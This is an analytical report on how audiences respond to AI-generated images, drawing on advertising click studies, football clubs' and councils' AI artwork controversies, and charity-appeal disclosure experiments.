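The siblings came from 202 advertisers. The full dataset runs from 3 June to 15 August 2023, but few AI-generated images can have appeared before the tool launched in July, so MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones* gives the siblings' period as one month. PPC Land's *AI ads perform as well as humans if they don't look AI* (2026) wrongly dates the data to 2025, which makes the images seem much newer than they are.

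### Click rates before and after controls

Among the siblings, advertisements with AI-generated images had a click-through rate of 0.76%, about a sixth higher than the 0.65% for those with human-made images.

The AI-generated images' lead in clicks disappeared when the researchers compared each one only with its siblings and adjusted for the date. Their estimate implies that the AI-generated images got about 7% fewer clicks, with a 95% interval from 19% fewer to 6% more. A second estimate, which also adjusted for the price of the advertising, the wording and the look of the picture, implies 4% fewer clicks, with an interval from 13% fewer to 6% more. Both intervals include no difference but exclude the lead in the raw figures.

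A lead like this can arise even when the choice of picture makes no difference. Suppose a gazebo firm's advertisement gets 100 clicks per 10,000 showings and a bank's gets 50, whichever picture each uses. Both are shown 10,000 times, but the gazebo firm uses an AI-generated picture for 8,000 of its showings and the bank for only 2,000. The AI-generated pictures then get 90 clicks from 10,000 showings and the human-made ones get 60, because the AI-generated pictures appeared more often in the gazebo advertisement, which gets more clicks with either picture.

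Slides by Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues, also titled *AI in disguise*, show four pairs of sibling advertisements for products that include gazebos and a bank account. Click rates ranged from 0.46% to 1.98% across the four campaigns, but the two advertisements in a pair never differed by more than 0.33 percentage points.

The first controlled estimate is probably the better guide for an advertiser choosing between pictures, because the second adjusts for features such as colour and contrast, which are among the things an image generator changes.

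Neither estimate is as good as a true experiment. Taboola's software decided which readers saw which advertisement and may have shown the siblings to different kinds of people. Some advertisers may also have uploaded pictures from other image generators, which the researchers would have counted as human-made. The researchers think this was rare, because Taboola's own tool was free and easier to use.

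The effect of AI also varied between advertisers. Small and inexperienced ones gained relatively more from it. Companies that buy advertisements to draw readers to pages full of other advertisements got fewer clicks when they used AI, perhaps because they had already refined their usual pictures through constant testing.

### What makes an advertisement look AI-made

Readers saw no notice that AI had made a picture, but some may have suspected it. To measure how AI-generated each picture looked, the researchers had five online workers rate each of the 1,751 different pictures from the sibling ads on a scale from "definitely human-made" to "definitely AI-generated".

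| Rating | AI-generated images | Human-made images |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely human-made | 6% | 10% |
| Likely human-made | 41% | 53% |
| Not sure | 12% | 12% |
| Likely AI-generated | 33% | 22% |
| Definitely AI-generated | 8% | 3% |

The Technical University of Munich says in its summary that people perceived about 59% of the AI-generated advertisements as "potentially human-made". That figure combines the 47% that people took for human work and the 12% they rated "not sure". They also suspected that a quarter of the human-made pictures were AI-generated, so they did only slightly better than chance. A person reading the news would probably notice fewer signs of AI than these raters, who were looking for them.

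Strong colour made people suspect AI, and the AI-generated pictures were in fact more colourful on average. Warm tones were another accurate clue.

Pictures with a face looked more human-made than pictures without one, especially if the face was medium-sized or large. With other features held equal, a large face lowered the suspicion score by about half as much as being AI-generated raised it. But large faces were, if anything, more common in the AI-generated pictures. PPC Land reports that Taboola had built its own advice about using human imagery into the tool, so this may not be true of image generators in general.

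In these small pictures, a face was more likely to reassure viewers, which counts against the idea that artificial people are what gives AI away. The finding fits the experiments in which viewers took generated portraits for real ones. Bad faces do exist, and viewers complained about the people in Coca-Cola's 2024 film.

People also suspected AI when a picture contained text, presumably because image generators were known for garbling it, but the AI-generated pictures contained text less often than the human-made ones.

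The evidence on polish has changed between versions of the study. In the January 2025 version, pictures that scored higher for aesthetics looked more human-made. *AI in Disguise* (Netzer, 2026), an abstract for a conference talk on the newer version, instead lists high aesthetics as a sign of AI. The newer analysis includes six more visual features, such as visual complexity, which could have changed the estimate. Taboola's announcement also names overly polished pictures as a sign of AI, which matches the complaints about glossy food on menus. The findings on strong colour and large faces are safer to rely on because they are the same in both versions.

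Together, the measured features, including whether AI had made the image, explained only about 12% of the variation in how AI-made the images looked. Much of the rest may come from details that such measurements miss, such as a chair with five legs, and some comes from disagreement among five raters.

### Clicks on images that do not look AI-made

AI-generated images that did not look AI-made had the highest click rate. The table gives clicks per 10,000 showings, before any controls. Images the raters were unsure about count as not looking AI-made.

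| | Did not look AI-made | Looked AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 79 | 62 |
| Human-made | 67 | 55 |

These are raw figures, with the same weakness as the overall ones, but part of the pattern remained in the comparison between siblings. Among images that looked definitely human-made, the AI-generated ones got about a third more clicks than the human-made ones. This advantage shrank as images looked more AI-generated, and disappeared just past "not sure". Among images that looked definitely AI-generated, the AI-generated ones got about a fifth fewer clicks than the human-made ones.

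Exner and colleagues conclude that AI-generated advertisements do best when they don't look AI-made, and they attribute this to people's aversion to AI. That explanation is plausible, and it would be striking if readers acted on a suspicion that nobody had prompted. But the researchers did not alter the same picture to make it look more or less AI-made. An ugly or confusing picture may both look AI-made and get fewer clicks, without the reader ever thinking about AI.

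AI-generated pictures lost more clicks than human-made pictures that looked equally suspicious, which favours this second explanation. Readers had no way of knowing which pictures were really AI-generated, so if suspicion alone had put them off, both kinds should have lost about the same number of clicks. Something else about the AI-generated pictures must have mattered, and visible faults are an obvious candidate. A human-made picture might look just as suspicious because it is a brightly coloured illustration, with nothing wrong with it.

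The pictures are also old. The researchers recreated 48 of them with Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5, both from 2024, and people found the new versions somewhat less AI-like on average, though ratings still varied widely between pictures. Nobody ran the new versions as advertisements, so we don't know how many clicks they would get.

### What a click says about attitudes

Advertisers on Taboola did not clearly lose clicks by using AI-generated pictures. This is compatible with the dislike of AI in advertising that Gallup found, because people cannot object to AI they have not noticed. NYU Stern reports that in a different field test, fully AI-made advertisements raised click-through rates by up to 19%. But labelling them as AI-made reduced clicks by 31%, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*.

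People can also click on an advertisement without approving of its image. One caption in the study was "Unsold Gazebos Are Selling Almost For Nothing!", and someone who clicked on it was probably interested in the price.

An AI-generated picture could also annoy 1,000 of every 10,000 viewers without changing the click-through rate, if none of them would have clicked anyway. Most of the anger at Coca-Cola would not show up in this kind of data.

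Purchases are a stricter test than clicks, but the study's evidence on them is weaker. In campaigns aimed at sales, people who clicked on an advertisement with an AI-generated image were about as likely to buy as people who clicked on one without. The estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from about 5% fewer purchases per click to 46% more. It is still some evidence that AI-generated images were not attracting large numbers of useless clicks.

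AI did worse on another measure, sales impact. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) describes a test, run with the research firm Ipsos, of human-made and AI-made advertisements based on the same brief. For the AI-made ones, AI did everything from interpreting the strategy to producing the finished advertisement. On Taboola, a person at the company had already decided what to sell and which picture to use, and AI often supplied only the image.

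### An Instagram campaign with selected images

A smaller study found a clear advantage for AI, using images that had gone through much more selection. Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura, who study marketing, ran advertisements on Instagram for a company that sells outdoor activities. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a press release from the association that publishes the study, gives the average click-through rates:

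| Source of the images | Click-through rate | Clicks per 10,000 showings |
|---|---|---|
| AI system trained on approval and clicks | 0.98% | 98 |
| AI system aiming only for attractive images | 0.78% | 78 |
| Professional designer | 0.65% | 65 |

The winning images were landscapes. The system learned from 135,719 pictures how landscapes are usually laid out, and could then vary the arrangement of sky, trees, water and mountains as well as the style (Daviet and Nishimura, 2026, *Online Appendix*).

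Two other neural networks were trained to help select the pictures. One predicted whether the company's managers would accept a picture as suitable for the brand, and the other predicted its click-through rate. The researchers tested a batch of pictures, gave both networks the results, and used the networks to choose the next batch. At first they chose pictures to learn as much as possible from each batch rather than to get the most clicks. After nine rounds, the system produced a final set of pictures that were predicted to be acceptable to the managers and to attract clicks.

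This was difficult because the pictures that managers were expected to accept were mostly not the ones that people were expected to click on. A company that lets its managers choose the images they like best may therefore be giving up clicks, whoever makes the images.

The 51% lead over the designer reflects the selection process as much as the image generator. The system had nine rounds of data on what this company's audience clicked, and the press release does not mention the designer getting any. A designer who could see the results and try again eight times might have improved a lot too. The AI system designed only to make attractive images is a fairer comparison. It also beat the designer on average, but click rates varied so much between its images that this lead is less certain.

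Landscapes are also an easy subject for AI, because they have no hands, eyes or smiles to get wrong and few people know exactly where the trees on a hillside should be. The result may not apply to an advertisement showing a family in a tent.

INFORMS presents a second test, 18 months later, as confirmation that the AI images' advantage lasts. During a busy booking season, and with no further training, the AI images had a click-through rate of 3.38%, compared with 3.24% for the company's current human-designed campaign. That is a relative lead of only 4%, much smaller than in the first test. If the season is what raised both rates, it made far more difference than the choice between AI and a designer.

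## Football clubs and leagues that post AI-generated images

Some football supporters complain in public when an AI-generated picture shows their club's badge or ground incorrectly. They know both well enough to spot mistakes, whereas few people who saw the outdoor company's Instagram advertisements could have known whether the hills in them were real.

### AC Horsens

In October 2026 AC Horsens, a club in Denmark's top division, posted three AI-generated pictures on Facebook before a match against Randers FC. In one, the club asked which team could really call itself "the horses". The nickname normally belongs to Randers, but the first five letters of "Horsens" spell the English word "horse".

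Commenters reacted badly to the joke. *Superliga-klub sablet ned af fans efter AI-billeder* (Trolle, 2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., quotes seven of the comments. One person asked whether the club had been hacked, and others called the pictures embarrassing. Another asked whether everything the club posted from now on would be AI, and called that an admission of failure. One supporter wrote that "our logo" had the wrong proportions and that a logo is sacred.

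The complaint about the badge is about a fault in the picture, while the one about future posts is about the decision to use AI. None of the seven people called the pictures eerie.

In the captions, the club called the pictures an "unofficial match advertisement", admitted that there was AI all over them and said they were just for fun. It is unclear whether the club wrote this at the start or only after the broadcaster TV 2 Sport asked about the posts. If the notice was there from the start, people objected even though the club had been open about using AI. Either way, the notice does not excuse the wrong badge, because the joke about horses would have worked just as well with the correct one.

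AC Horsens declined to give an interview but said it had dropped any further AI-generated horse posts before the match. It did not promise to give up AI altogether.

### Crystal Palace and England

The following month the London club Crystal Palace posted an AI-generated picture of its own ground, Selhurst Park. Fear (2026) reports in *Crystal Palace tried to get away with posting AI* that fans harshly criticized it. One comment was "Imagine not having a photo of your own stadium".

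Crystal Palace F.C. has plenty of photos. Its gallery *Season in Pictures* (2026) includes one from every home match of the previous season. The club could have used one of these at no extra cost instead of an AI-generated image.

England's men's team had a similar problem in March 2026 with a five-second video announcing its new kits. The video showed a car outside the "Three Lions Inn", named after the lions on England's badge. A second sign below read "IV Omree Lionss", and commenters inferred from the lettering that AI had been used. *England team's World Cup kit teaser accused of being AI slop* (Hilder, 2026) reports that one person asked whoever had approved the video to explain what the second sign meant. Another pointed out that England has some of the world's best artists and graphic designers.

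### Why supporters care about a badge or a ground

Supporters see their club's badge on shirts, scarves and tickets for years, so they can spot a change in its proportions that a stranger would miss. But in Diel and MacDorman's experiment, the eerie effect was weakest for houses, so a distorted stadium may look wrong to supporters without feeling uncanny.

A mistake in the badge may also make supporters think that nobody at the club looked closely or cared. Andrew Weatherstone, a graphic designer interviewed by Merseysport Live (2026), says a sports club's brand is different from those of other businesses "because it's owned by the fans". He thinks clubs that use AI graphics look cheap. Weatherstone has a professional interest in this view, since clubs that don't use AI might hire designers like him, but the supporter who wrote about "our logo" also seems to feel that the brand belongs to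 the fans.

The badge is the easiest of these faults to fix, because a designer can paste the official version over the image generator's approximation. That would satisfy the supporter who complained about proportions, but not the one who called the use of AI an admission of failure.

Many fake AI-generated posts about athletes circulate online, and the risk-management company Alethea advises fans to check news on teams' official channels, according to Reuters' *Global sports face challenges from 'AI slop' misinformation* (2026). That advice works less well if the official channels post invented scenes. Maclean's reports in *The AI Slopification of Sports Fandom* that the Colorado Rockies, an American baseball team, posted an AI-generated image of a player making a diving catch. Someone who had missed the game might have taken it for a photograph of a real catch.

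Some clubs now treat avoiding AI as a selling point with their supporters. In April 2026 the German club Borussia Dortmund posted that "AI will never replace graphic designers". The Baseline's *Fans Hate When Teams Do This* describes a viral post in which the Minnesota Timberwolves, a basketball team, said that none of their graphics are AI-generated.

### Players who did not agree to appear

A dispute in Australia in October 2026 was about players' consent to appear in AI-generated videos. Sportsbet, the official gambling partner of the Australian Football League (AFL), had been posting videos in which players delivered lines from films, television programmes and speeches. Guardian Australia reported that the league had told Sportsbet to delete them and stop using players in this way without their permission.

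Bot Mutiny's *AFL Tells Sportsbet to Stop Using Players in AI-Generated Videos Without Permission* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report, describes two of the videos. In one, Lachie Neale accepts an award at his new club and thanks himself at length, imitating a 2018 speech by the rapper Snoop Dogg. In the other, Will Ashcroft speaks a line from the television series *Ozark*. Sportsbet removed the videos from Instagram after the Guardian contacted it.

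The players' union had written to the league the week before. It argued that the videos broke the players' collective agreement, and its head of legal affairs, Alex Taverner, said that AI-generated images of players need their approval. The agreement does not mention AI, but it lets Sportsbet use players' images without asking in some circumstances. Zero Hanger reports that many players had not known they needed to opt out. So the dispute is partly about how far that permission extends. Unlike footage of Neale kicking a goal, the video shows him boasting in words he never spoke.

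The players' permission would have resolved this objection, even if the videos had looked terrible. Better image quality would not have resolved it, and could have strengthened it by making the false speech more believable. The Horsens badge, by contrast, needed better drawing, and there was nobody to ask for consent.

The Baseline reports that fans criticised the Indiana Fever, an American basketball team, over a picture that gave its player Caitlin Clark a new AI hand. Clark joked about the hand, according to the report.

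In the Guardian's report, the union and a senator, David Pocock, objected to the videos, but the case does not show what supporters thought of them. Pocock objected to the lack of consent and the promotion of gambling. In a British case that also involved gambling, the advertising regulator, the ASA, received two complaints about a betting firm's AI parody of the footballer Trent Alexander-Arnold giving a farewell speech. The complainants thought he might appeal strongly to under-18s, an objection that would apply equally to a video he had filmed himself.

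### AI designs and videos that found an audience

Manchester City gave its supporters a reason to like AI by letting them use it to design a shirt. The club's kit maker, Puma, held a competition using its AI Creator, which turns written descriptions into kit designs. Dezeen's *Manchester City and Puma unveil AI-designed kit* reports more than 180,000 submissions. Fans then voted on a shortlist of ten. The winning design, by a fan called Elliot, was a white shirt with a two-tone blue sash, and it became the team's third kit. Some people online compared it to a Chelsea away shirt from 2003.

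As with Coca-Cola's Create Real Magic website, the reason for using AI was clear, because most supporters cannot draw a professional-looking shirt. Supporters also have no correct version of a new shirt to compare a design with. There were many entries, but one person may have submitted several, and supporters who dislike AI had little reason to take part.

AI-generated football videos by other accounts have attracted far larger audiences. *The 2026 World Cup, Anime Edition* (Chowdhury and Chang, 2026) collected 2,021 Instagram posts from April to August 2026 by searching for "anime" and "world cup". The videos show real footballers as Japanese-style animated characters. Kylian Mbappé appears in 305 of them and Lionel Messi in 253. The researchers checked 100 at random and found that all were AI-generated.

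Together the posts had about 490 million views, an average of roughly 240,000 each. Chowdhury and Chang warn that views are not direct evidence of approval. Repetition also adds to the total, since about half of the 1,548 videos they tested for reuse shared material with at least one other. Still, the posts would probably not have drawn this many views if most football fans found such videos repellent. Viewers do not expect a cartoon Messi to be accurate, so the complaint people made about the badge and the stadium does not apply here. Taverner's objection still could, if the players had not agreed to appear.

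Supporters can object to AI images even when the club didn't make them and wasn't using them to save money. JOE reports that supporters had apparently used AI to make banners displayed at Manchester United's ground, Old Trafford, and that other fans mocked the banners. One United fan, a graphic artist, offered to help with the banners so that nobody would need AI. The artist may have felt that a banner should show some effort by the people holding it up.

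### Surveys of sports fans

Responses to surveys commissioned by companies are much more favorable than the comments. IBM (2025) reports that 63% of 20,864 sports fans in 12 countries trusted AI-generated sports content, and 85% saw value in using AI in their experience of sport.

Probably few of the fans took "AI-generated sports content" to mean images, such as a picture of a stadium. Their top priorities for AI were real-time match updates (35%) and personalised content (30%), and 56% wanted AI-powered insights and commentary. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use the phrase similarly in *AI-personalized sports experiences*, giving highlights, recommendation feeds, chatbots and statistics as examples. A fan who trusts an app to report the number of corners correctly could still hate an AI-generated poster.

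IBM sells AI services to sports organisations, so it benefits from a finding that fans want them. Its survey covered about 2,000 people in some countries and 1,000 in others, and IBM did not weight the answers by population. A fan in the United Arab Emirates therefore counted for far more than a fan in India, so the 63% is not an estimate for all sports fans.

In the next survey, IBM (2026) found that trust had fallen from 63% to 59%, although the share of fans who use AI had risen from 52% to 69%. IBM suggests that familiarity may increase trust, because 74% of AI users trusted the content, compared with 27% of non-users. But people who already trust AI may also be more willing to use it. If each group had trusted the content at its 2026 rate in 2025, overall trust that year would have been about 51%, not 63%. Trust must therefore have fallen among users, non-users or both, and by more than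 the four-point drop suggests.

An independent survey found more opposition, even to a statistical use of AI. Siena Research Institute's *A Majority of Americans, 54-26% View It as Good For Sports* (2026) reports that 49% of US residents thought AI predictions during live games were bad for sports, while 28% thought they were good. Some of the critics may have worried about betting or spoiling the suspense. None of these surveys covered AI-generated pictures, so they cannot show whether the people who complained to AC Horsens or Crystal Palace were typical.

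### Who writes the comments

Many supporters never see these posts. YouGov's *The role of social media* found in 2025 that about half of British sports fans were likely to follow their favourite teams and athletes on social media, with eight in ten of those aged 18 to 34 likely to do so but only four in ten of those aged 55 and over. IBM's full 2026 report found that only 32% of football fans engaged with social media posts about their favourite sports, teams or players. Fewer still will comment. Since young adults are also the most negative about AI in advertising, comments under a club's post probably make its supporters look more hostile than they are.

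Some commenters may not support the club. A post that teases Randers is likely to attract Randers fans, who would enjoy calling it embarrassing whatever they thought of AI. Journalists then choose which comments to quote, and mild ones are less newsworthy. Maclean's describes reactions to AI posts by American baseball teams as generally negative, but gives no count. Scoring the comments with software would not solve these problems.

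Likes can give a different impression from comments. Troy University in Alabama posted an AI-generated image in October 2025 after its team beat South Alabama. TrojanVision's *Social media and AI* (2025) reports that the post got many likes and reposts, and several complaints about the AI. People who liked it may have been celebrating the win and barely looked at the picture.

Comments on AI images can also express anger about something else. One person at Troy contrasted the "AI slop" with the university's spending on a rebrand, new buildings and an indoor practice facility. *Image Repair Differences Between Human and AI-Generated Messaging*, an experiment with fans of the Chicago White Sox baseball team, shows that comments can also differ greatly from controlled results. Fans saw the owner's real apology, an AI-written one or no message, and their opinion of the club and willingness to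 buy season tickets did not differ significantly between the groups. Social media posts, however, were strongly negative and targeted the owner himself.

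## Councils and community events that use AI-generated artwork

Since 2025, councils in Bristol, Bedford and Scarborough have all drawn complaints about AI-generated images. Residents have a claim on their council's pictures because they pay for them through their taxes, and some residents are artists who could have made the pictures for a fee.

### Bristol's course booklet

Bristol City Council put an apparently AI-generated picture on the cover of a booklet advertising courses for adults, including painting and design. The people in it had the wrong number of fingers and toes and were tinted yellow like characters from *The Simpsons*, according to *AI art Illustrator blasts council's 'misguided' move* (McIntyre, 2025), a report in the Bristol Post.

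Adam Birch, a local designer and illustrator, found about ten more pictures inside the booklet that looked AI-generated. He called it a kick in the teeth for the city's creative community, although he hoped the decision was misguided and not malicious. "Something devoid of creativity is being used to promote creativity," he said.

The extra fingers showed that the picture was AI-generated, but correcting them would not have resolved Birch's complaint, which depends on the booklet's purpose. The same cover would have been less ironic on a guide to bin collections. An obvious alternative was to use a picture made by someone on one of the council's own courses.

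### Bedford's restaurant campaign

In May 2026 Bedford Borough Council invited town-centre restaurants to join a summer competition called the Bedford Restaurants World Cup. It posted an AI-generated picture of a made-up mayor with footballers in 1966-style England shirts and John Bunyan, the seventeenth-century author of *The Pilgrim's Progress*.

Bedford Independent's *Bedford Borough Council criticised over AI-generated restaurant campaign image* reports that people on Facebook called the picture "depressing", "AI slop" and "cheapening". Several asked why the council had not used photographs, stock pictures or local artwork. One resident thought it suggested little effort had gone into the campaign. The Circus of Illustration, a local illustrators' group, also objected, citing copyright, lost work and art that all looks the same.

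The council replied that it used AI images only "sparingly". It said there was no obvious photograph of the 1966 team in Bedford town centre with Bunyan, and no budget for an artist because the competition would cost taxpayers nothing. It did not promise to do anything differently.

The point about the photograph is true, but the council needed such a strange scene only because it had chosen a joke about football. An illustrator could have drawn the scene, and a photograph of dinner in a Bedford restaurant would also have suited the campaign. The point about money is stronger, because no illustrator lost a fee if the council would otherwise have posted no picture.

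An opinion piece, Bedford Independent's *Bedford Borough Council’s restaurant campaign should have been made in Bedford*, argues that the council could have avoided AI without spending a lot. The writer suggests asking restaurants for photographs, searching the county archives, licensing stock pictures or giving the job to students at Bedford College. Most of these would cost little but take up staff time. The writer also suggests ringing the Bedford Independent and its sister paper, whose publisher might benefit. The writer says the publisher itself uses AI when resources are short, but not "to fake reality".

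### Scarborough's deckchairs

Scarborough, on the Yorkshire coast, became a spa town after Thomasin Farrer discovered mineral springs beneath its cliffs in 1626. Ten giant deckchairs now stand along the seafront and near other sights as part of the 400th anniversary celebrations. Each has a picture of a different moment in the town's history and a sign with a code to scan for more information.

After a competitive process, North Yorkshire Council appointed a local agency to make the trail, according to *AI row erupts over Scarborough's 400th birthday deckchairs* (Eichler, 2026). The council said the agency had used AI "alongside the skills, experience and creativity of its team".

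Numminen (2026) reports in *Artists ‘Feel Sick’ Over Council’s Use Of ‘AI Slop’* that dozens of artists and residents were "deeply disappointed" by the council's use of AI images. Adrian Riley, who designed a mural on Scarborough's tramway station, argued that the pictures were bad for tourism because people can see AI images anywhere but have to come to Scarborough to visit its artists' studios. Sally Gorham, who chairs a local studios charity, found the choice particularly disappointing while the town was campaigning to become the UK's first Town of Culture.

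Hannah Grahamslaw, a 25-year-old illustrator who draws Scarborough scenes, said that six months earlier somebody would have paid her to do this sort of work. She objected that AI art is stolen from real artists and damages the environment, and said its generic style was so ugly that it made her feel "a bit sick". She was describing ugliness and sameness, which are different from eeriness.

Another resident, Alex Waller, complained that the scenes were not accurate. Grahamslaw made a similar point when she said that local artists know what Scarborough Castle looks like. Accuracy matters more here than in Bedford's picture, because people follow a heritage trail partly to learn what happened, while nobody would take Bunyan's meeting with the footballers for history. A human artist can also draw a castle wrongly, but in either case the agency or the council could have checked the pictures against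 old prints and paintings of the town.

Nic Harne, the council's director for community development, defended the trail as temporary and said the council was delighted by the positive public response. He said the council would welcome input from local artists if it made a permanent version.

Later that month, Simon Myers, the councillor responsible for the arts, blamed the use of AI on particular circumstances in a "very short commission". This is plausible, since painting ten historical scenes by hand takes time, although a council knows about a 400th anniversary well in advance. Neither Harne nor Myers blamed a lack of money, and the anniversary programme included £100,000 of government money for a sculpture, according to the local news site This is the Coast.

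The council changed less than the headline *Human Artists To Be Prioritised For Future Commissions Following Scarborough AI Backlash* (Pells and Numminen, 2026) suggested. In the article, councillor Rich Maw asks Myers to commit to prioritising human artists for future commissions. Myers did not say that the council would do this. He said that creative people would share the concern about over-use of AI, and that the council hoped to give everybody opportunities to work with it.

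On 17 July, nine days after the first report of the complaints, the council advertised a commission for a mural in the town centre. North Yorkshire Council's *Scarborough Public Art Mural Brief* (2026) called for a professional artist and offered up to £17,500, which also had to cover materials, equipment hire and insurance. Numminen reports that the council particularly wanted to hear from people with links to the North Yorkshire coast.

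The council had probably started planning the mural before the row, rather than in response to the artists, because the brief already contained wall measurements and advice from conservation officers. The brief does not mention AI, so an artist could win the commission with an AI-generated design and then paint it by hand.

### Did other residents agree with the artists?

Harne and Myers gave no figures for the positive response to the deckchairs. Maw's account is better evidence, because he said that many people had welcomed the trail even though he was speaking up for the artists. But people could have enjoyed walking between the ten giant deckchairs without liking the pictures, or without knowing that AI had made them.

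Three of the four critics whom Numminen names work in the arts, and artists have more to lose than other residents. The Bedford Independent cites a report by a coalition of creative organisations in which 32% of illustrators said they had lost commissions or had projects cancelled because of generative AI. The coalition campaigns for stronger protection, and illustrators may not always know why a client stopped hiring them, but their worry is clearly about income.

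The YouGov survey found that most people in the United Kingdom share that worry, at least when asked about it. Artists and other residents may therefore largely agree about AI but differ over how much its use on a deckchair matters. Nobody has published a survey of the Scarborough trail's visitors, so we can't tell whether that is the case there. The council plans to review the trail when the celebrations end, and could ask visitors what they thought of the pictures separately from the trail.

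Many people may also pay little attention to where a picture comes from. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI-generated picture. Some of the AI-generated pictures were labelled. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little on average, and participants were poor at remembering where the picture came from. People might likewise pay little attention to a small AI-generated picture in a council leaflet, but they are more likely to notice a giant deckchair.

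### How the purpose changes the objection

Residents of Oakland, California, complained about a flyer with AI-generated artwork, although the image had no obvious fault. The flyer advertised First Fridays, a monthly street fair that local art galleries started in 2006, and showed people strolling past a building covered in pink flowers. One person wrote on Instagram, "You exist because of artists," and accused the organisers of stealing from artists.

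The organisers replied that they were a non-profit running a free event and could not afford to hire an artist. They also said they had significantly edited the picture. NPR's *AI Art Flyer Brings Controversy to Oakland First Fridays* (2025), a commentary, calls the flyer's appearance "fine" but objects that it does not make people wonder what an artist saw and hoped to express. The organisers' lack of money is a better excuse than Coca-Cola could offer, but it did not satisfy people who thought an event built on artists' work owed artists something.

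Bradford Literature Festival, another arts event, apologised in a statement called *AI-generated images* for the hurt caused by AI-made pictures in its 2023 branding. It accepted that some of them conflicted with its commitment to creative careers. An arts festival depends on the goodwill of the people who object most to such pictures, so it has more reason to apologise than a council promoting restaurants.

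In March 2025, Fingal County Council, north of Dublin, announced a "family and wheelchair friendly" food market at Swords Castle. Much of the criticism was about what the poster's picture showed, which gave people a poor idea of the venue. Dublin Inquirer's *To artists' ire, a council poster shows the hands of AI* describes a picture with no castle or children, half a man coming out of a countertop, and stallholders with an unclear number of fingers.

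The council said it had no photographs of the new market yet and planned to take some once it opened. This is a better reason than Bedford's, but the council could still have photographed the castle. The illustrator Eva Kelly called the picture "poor and unmemorable" and said that saving money was not a good enough reason to use AI.

Fingal's spokesperson could not confirm that AI had made the picture, because an outside designer had supplied it and the council could not find out where it came from. Scarborough's pictures also came from an outside agency. Councils that want to control their use of AI therefore need rules on it in their supplier contracts as well as their staff guidance. Dublin City Council, which says it does not use generative AI in its own marketing, plans to ask its suppliers how they use it.

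In the Russian city of Volgograd, a resident complained that an apparently AI-generated poster at a bus stop was disrespectful to soldiers. The poster was for Victory Day, which marks the defeat of Nazi Germany, and showed a column of Soviet troops with smeared faces, unfinished epaulettes and crooked buttons. The resident called it not just shoddy work but "outright mockery", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Volgograd authorities defend apparent AI use after residents spot telltale signs*.

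City officials said the poster came from a real photograph of soldiers marching through Berlin in May 1945, which somebody had edited "using modern technology" to look like a painting. They said the brushstrokes hid details. Brushstrokes might explain the blurred faces, but not the yellow cap cord hanging from one soldier's ears. The officials' account does not rule out AI. If an image generator redrew the photograph, it replaced the faces of real soldiers with invented ones, which some people might find more disrespectful than a wholly imaginary scene.

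Of these pictures, the Volgograd poster comes closest to the uncanny valley, since residents said some of the background faces were barely recognisable as faces. But the man who complained was angry that such a poster was used for that occasion. He would probably have seen smeared faces in a funfair advertisement as merely bad work.

### Posters as a sign of care

By 2026, people often complained about the number of AI-made posters and flyers as well as their quality. The Circus of Illustration said it was disheartened that "so many local companies, groups and organisations" relied on AI for pictures, though this is an impression from people who look out for AI images. Charity Digital reports that 16.4% of British charities were using AI-generated images, according to research by the film-making company The Saltways. Bracegirdle, in *AI-generated imagery in the charity sector…we need to talk*,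 says the company surveyed 116 professionals, so this rough figure probably represents 19 people.

Many critics think an AI-made poster shows that the organisers did not care. The Circus of Illustration says so directly, and the Bedford opinion piece argues that a council's choice of picture signals its standards and values. This is a natural inference for someone who has only the poster to go on, because organisers who missed an image error, such as a man growing out of a countertop, may not have checked the opening times either.

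A volunteer may spend months organising a fair and ten minutes on the flyer, though, so the effort put into a poster is a poor measure of the effort put into the event. Cheaply made flyers were also common before AI, and it is fairer to compare AI artwork with whatever the organisers would otherwise have used. James Humphreys, a councillor in Fingal, thought the market picture was better than some of the council's earlier graphics, which staff had made themselves with a simple design program. His view was unusual among the people quoted in these disputes, but the illustrators were comparing the picture with professional work rather than with what the council had produced before.

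Researchers proposed that people's reactions to advertisements like Coca-Cola's depend on how well AI suits the task. That idea does not explain these cases well. Image generators are better suited to Bedford's impossible scene than to a fruit stall, yet people disliked both pictures.

### Experiments with charity appeals

Like councils, charities have little money and depend on public trust, and researchers have tested charities' pictures more carefully than councils'. In *Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation*, Baek, Kim and Kim (2024) ran three experiments with charity advertisements in the United States. They made every picture with the image generator DALL·E 3 and changed only the notice about its origin, so differences in quality cannot explain the results.

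In the first experiment, 226 people saw an appeal, either with a notice that AI had generated it or with no notice. In the third, 180 people saw an appeal for the wildlife charity WWF, with a notice crediting either AI or, falsely, "a professional wildlife photographer". The researchers told them that some would win a $2 bonus and asked how much of it they would give to WWF.

| Average result | No mention of AI | Notice says AI |
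|---|---|---|
| Credibility out of 7, first experiment | 4.19 | 3.56 |
| Attitude to the appeal out of 7, first experiment | 3.85 | 3.33 |
| Credibility out of 7, third experiment | 5.54 | 4.59 |
| Donation out of $2, third experiment | $1.61 | $1.20 |

The notice lowered credibility in both the first and third experiments. In the third, the photographer's credit may have caused some of the difference by raising people's trust, but this cannot explain the result in the first, where the other group saw no notice.

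The result for donations is less reliable. The drop of 41 cents is about a quarter of the gift, but it only just passed the usual test for statistical significance. The paper also gives standard deviations, which measure how widely the donations varied, of $1.32 and $1.35. For amounts between $0 and $2, the standard deviation can't be much above $1, even if half the people gave nothing and half gave everything. Either the paper misreports the numbers or the scale differed from the one it describes.

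In the second experiment, with 360 people, the notice lowered attitudes to the appeal by 0.54 points among those who thought AI was similar to a human and by 1.26 points among those who thought it was more like a machine. If people disliked AI-made appeals because they find human-like machines creepy, the drop should have been larger in the first group. But the researchers showed the appeal before asking people how they saw AI, so the notice may have influenced their answers.

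Charity Right, a British charity that provides school meals, ran an unannounced live test during Ramadan in 2023. It used Meta's advertising system to show either a photograph of a girl in Sudan or an AI-generated version of the same scene. Abbas (2025), in *Charity Right*, reports that the two kinds of image raised almost the same amount. When the charity later revealed the test and asked for opinions on Reddit, some people liked the saving and others called the pictures dishonest.

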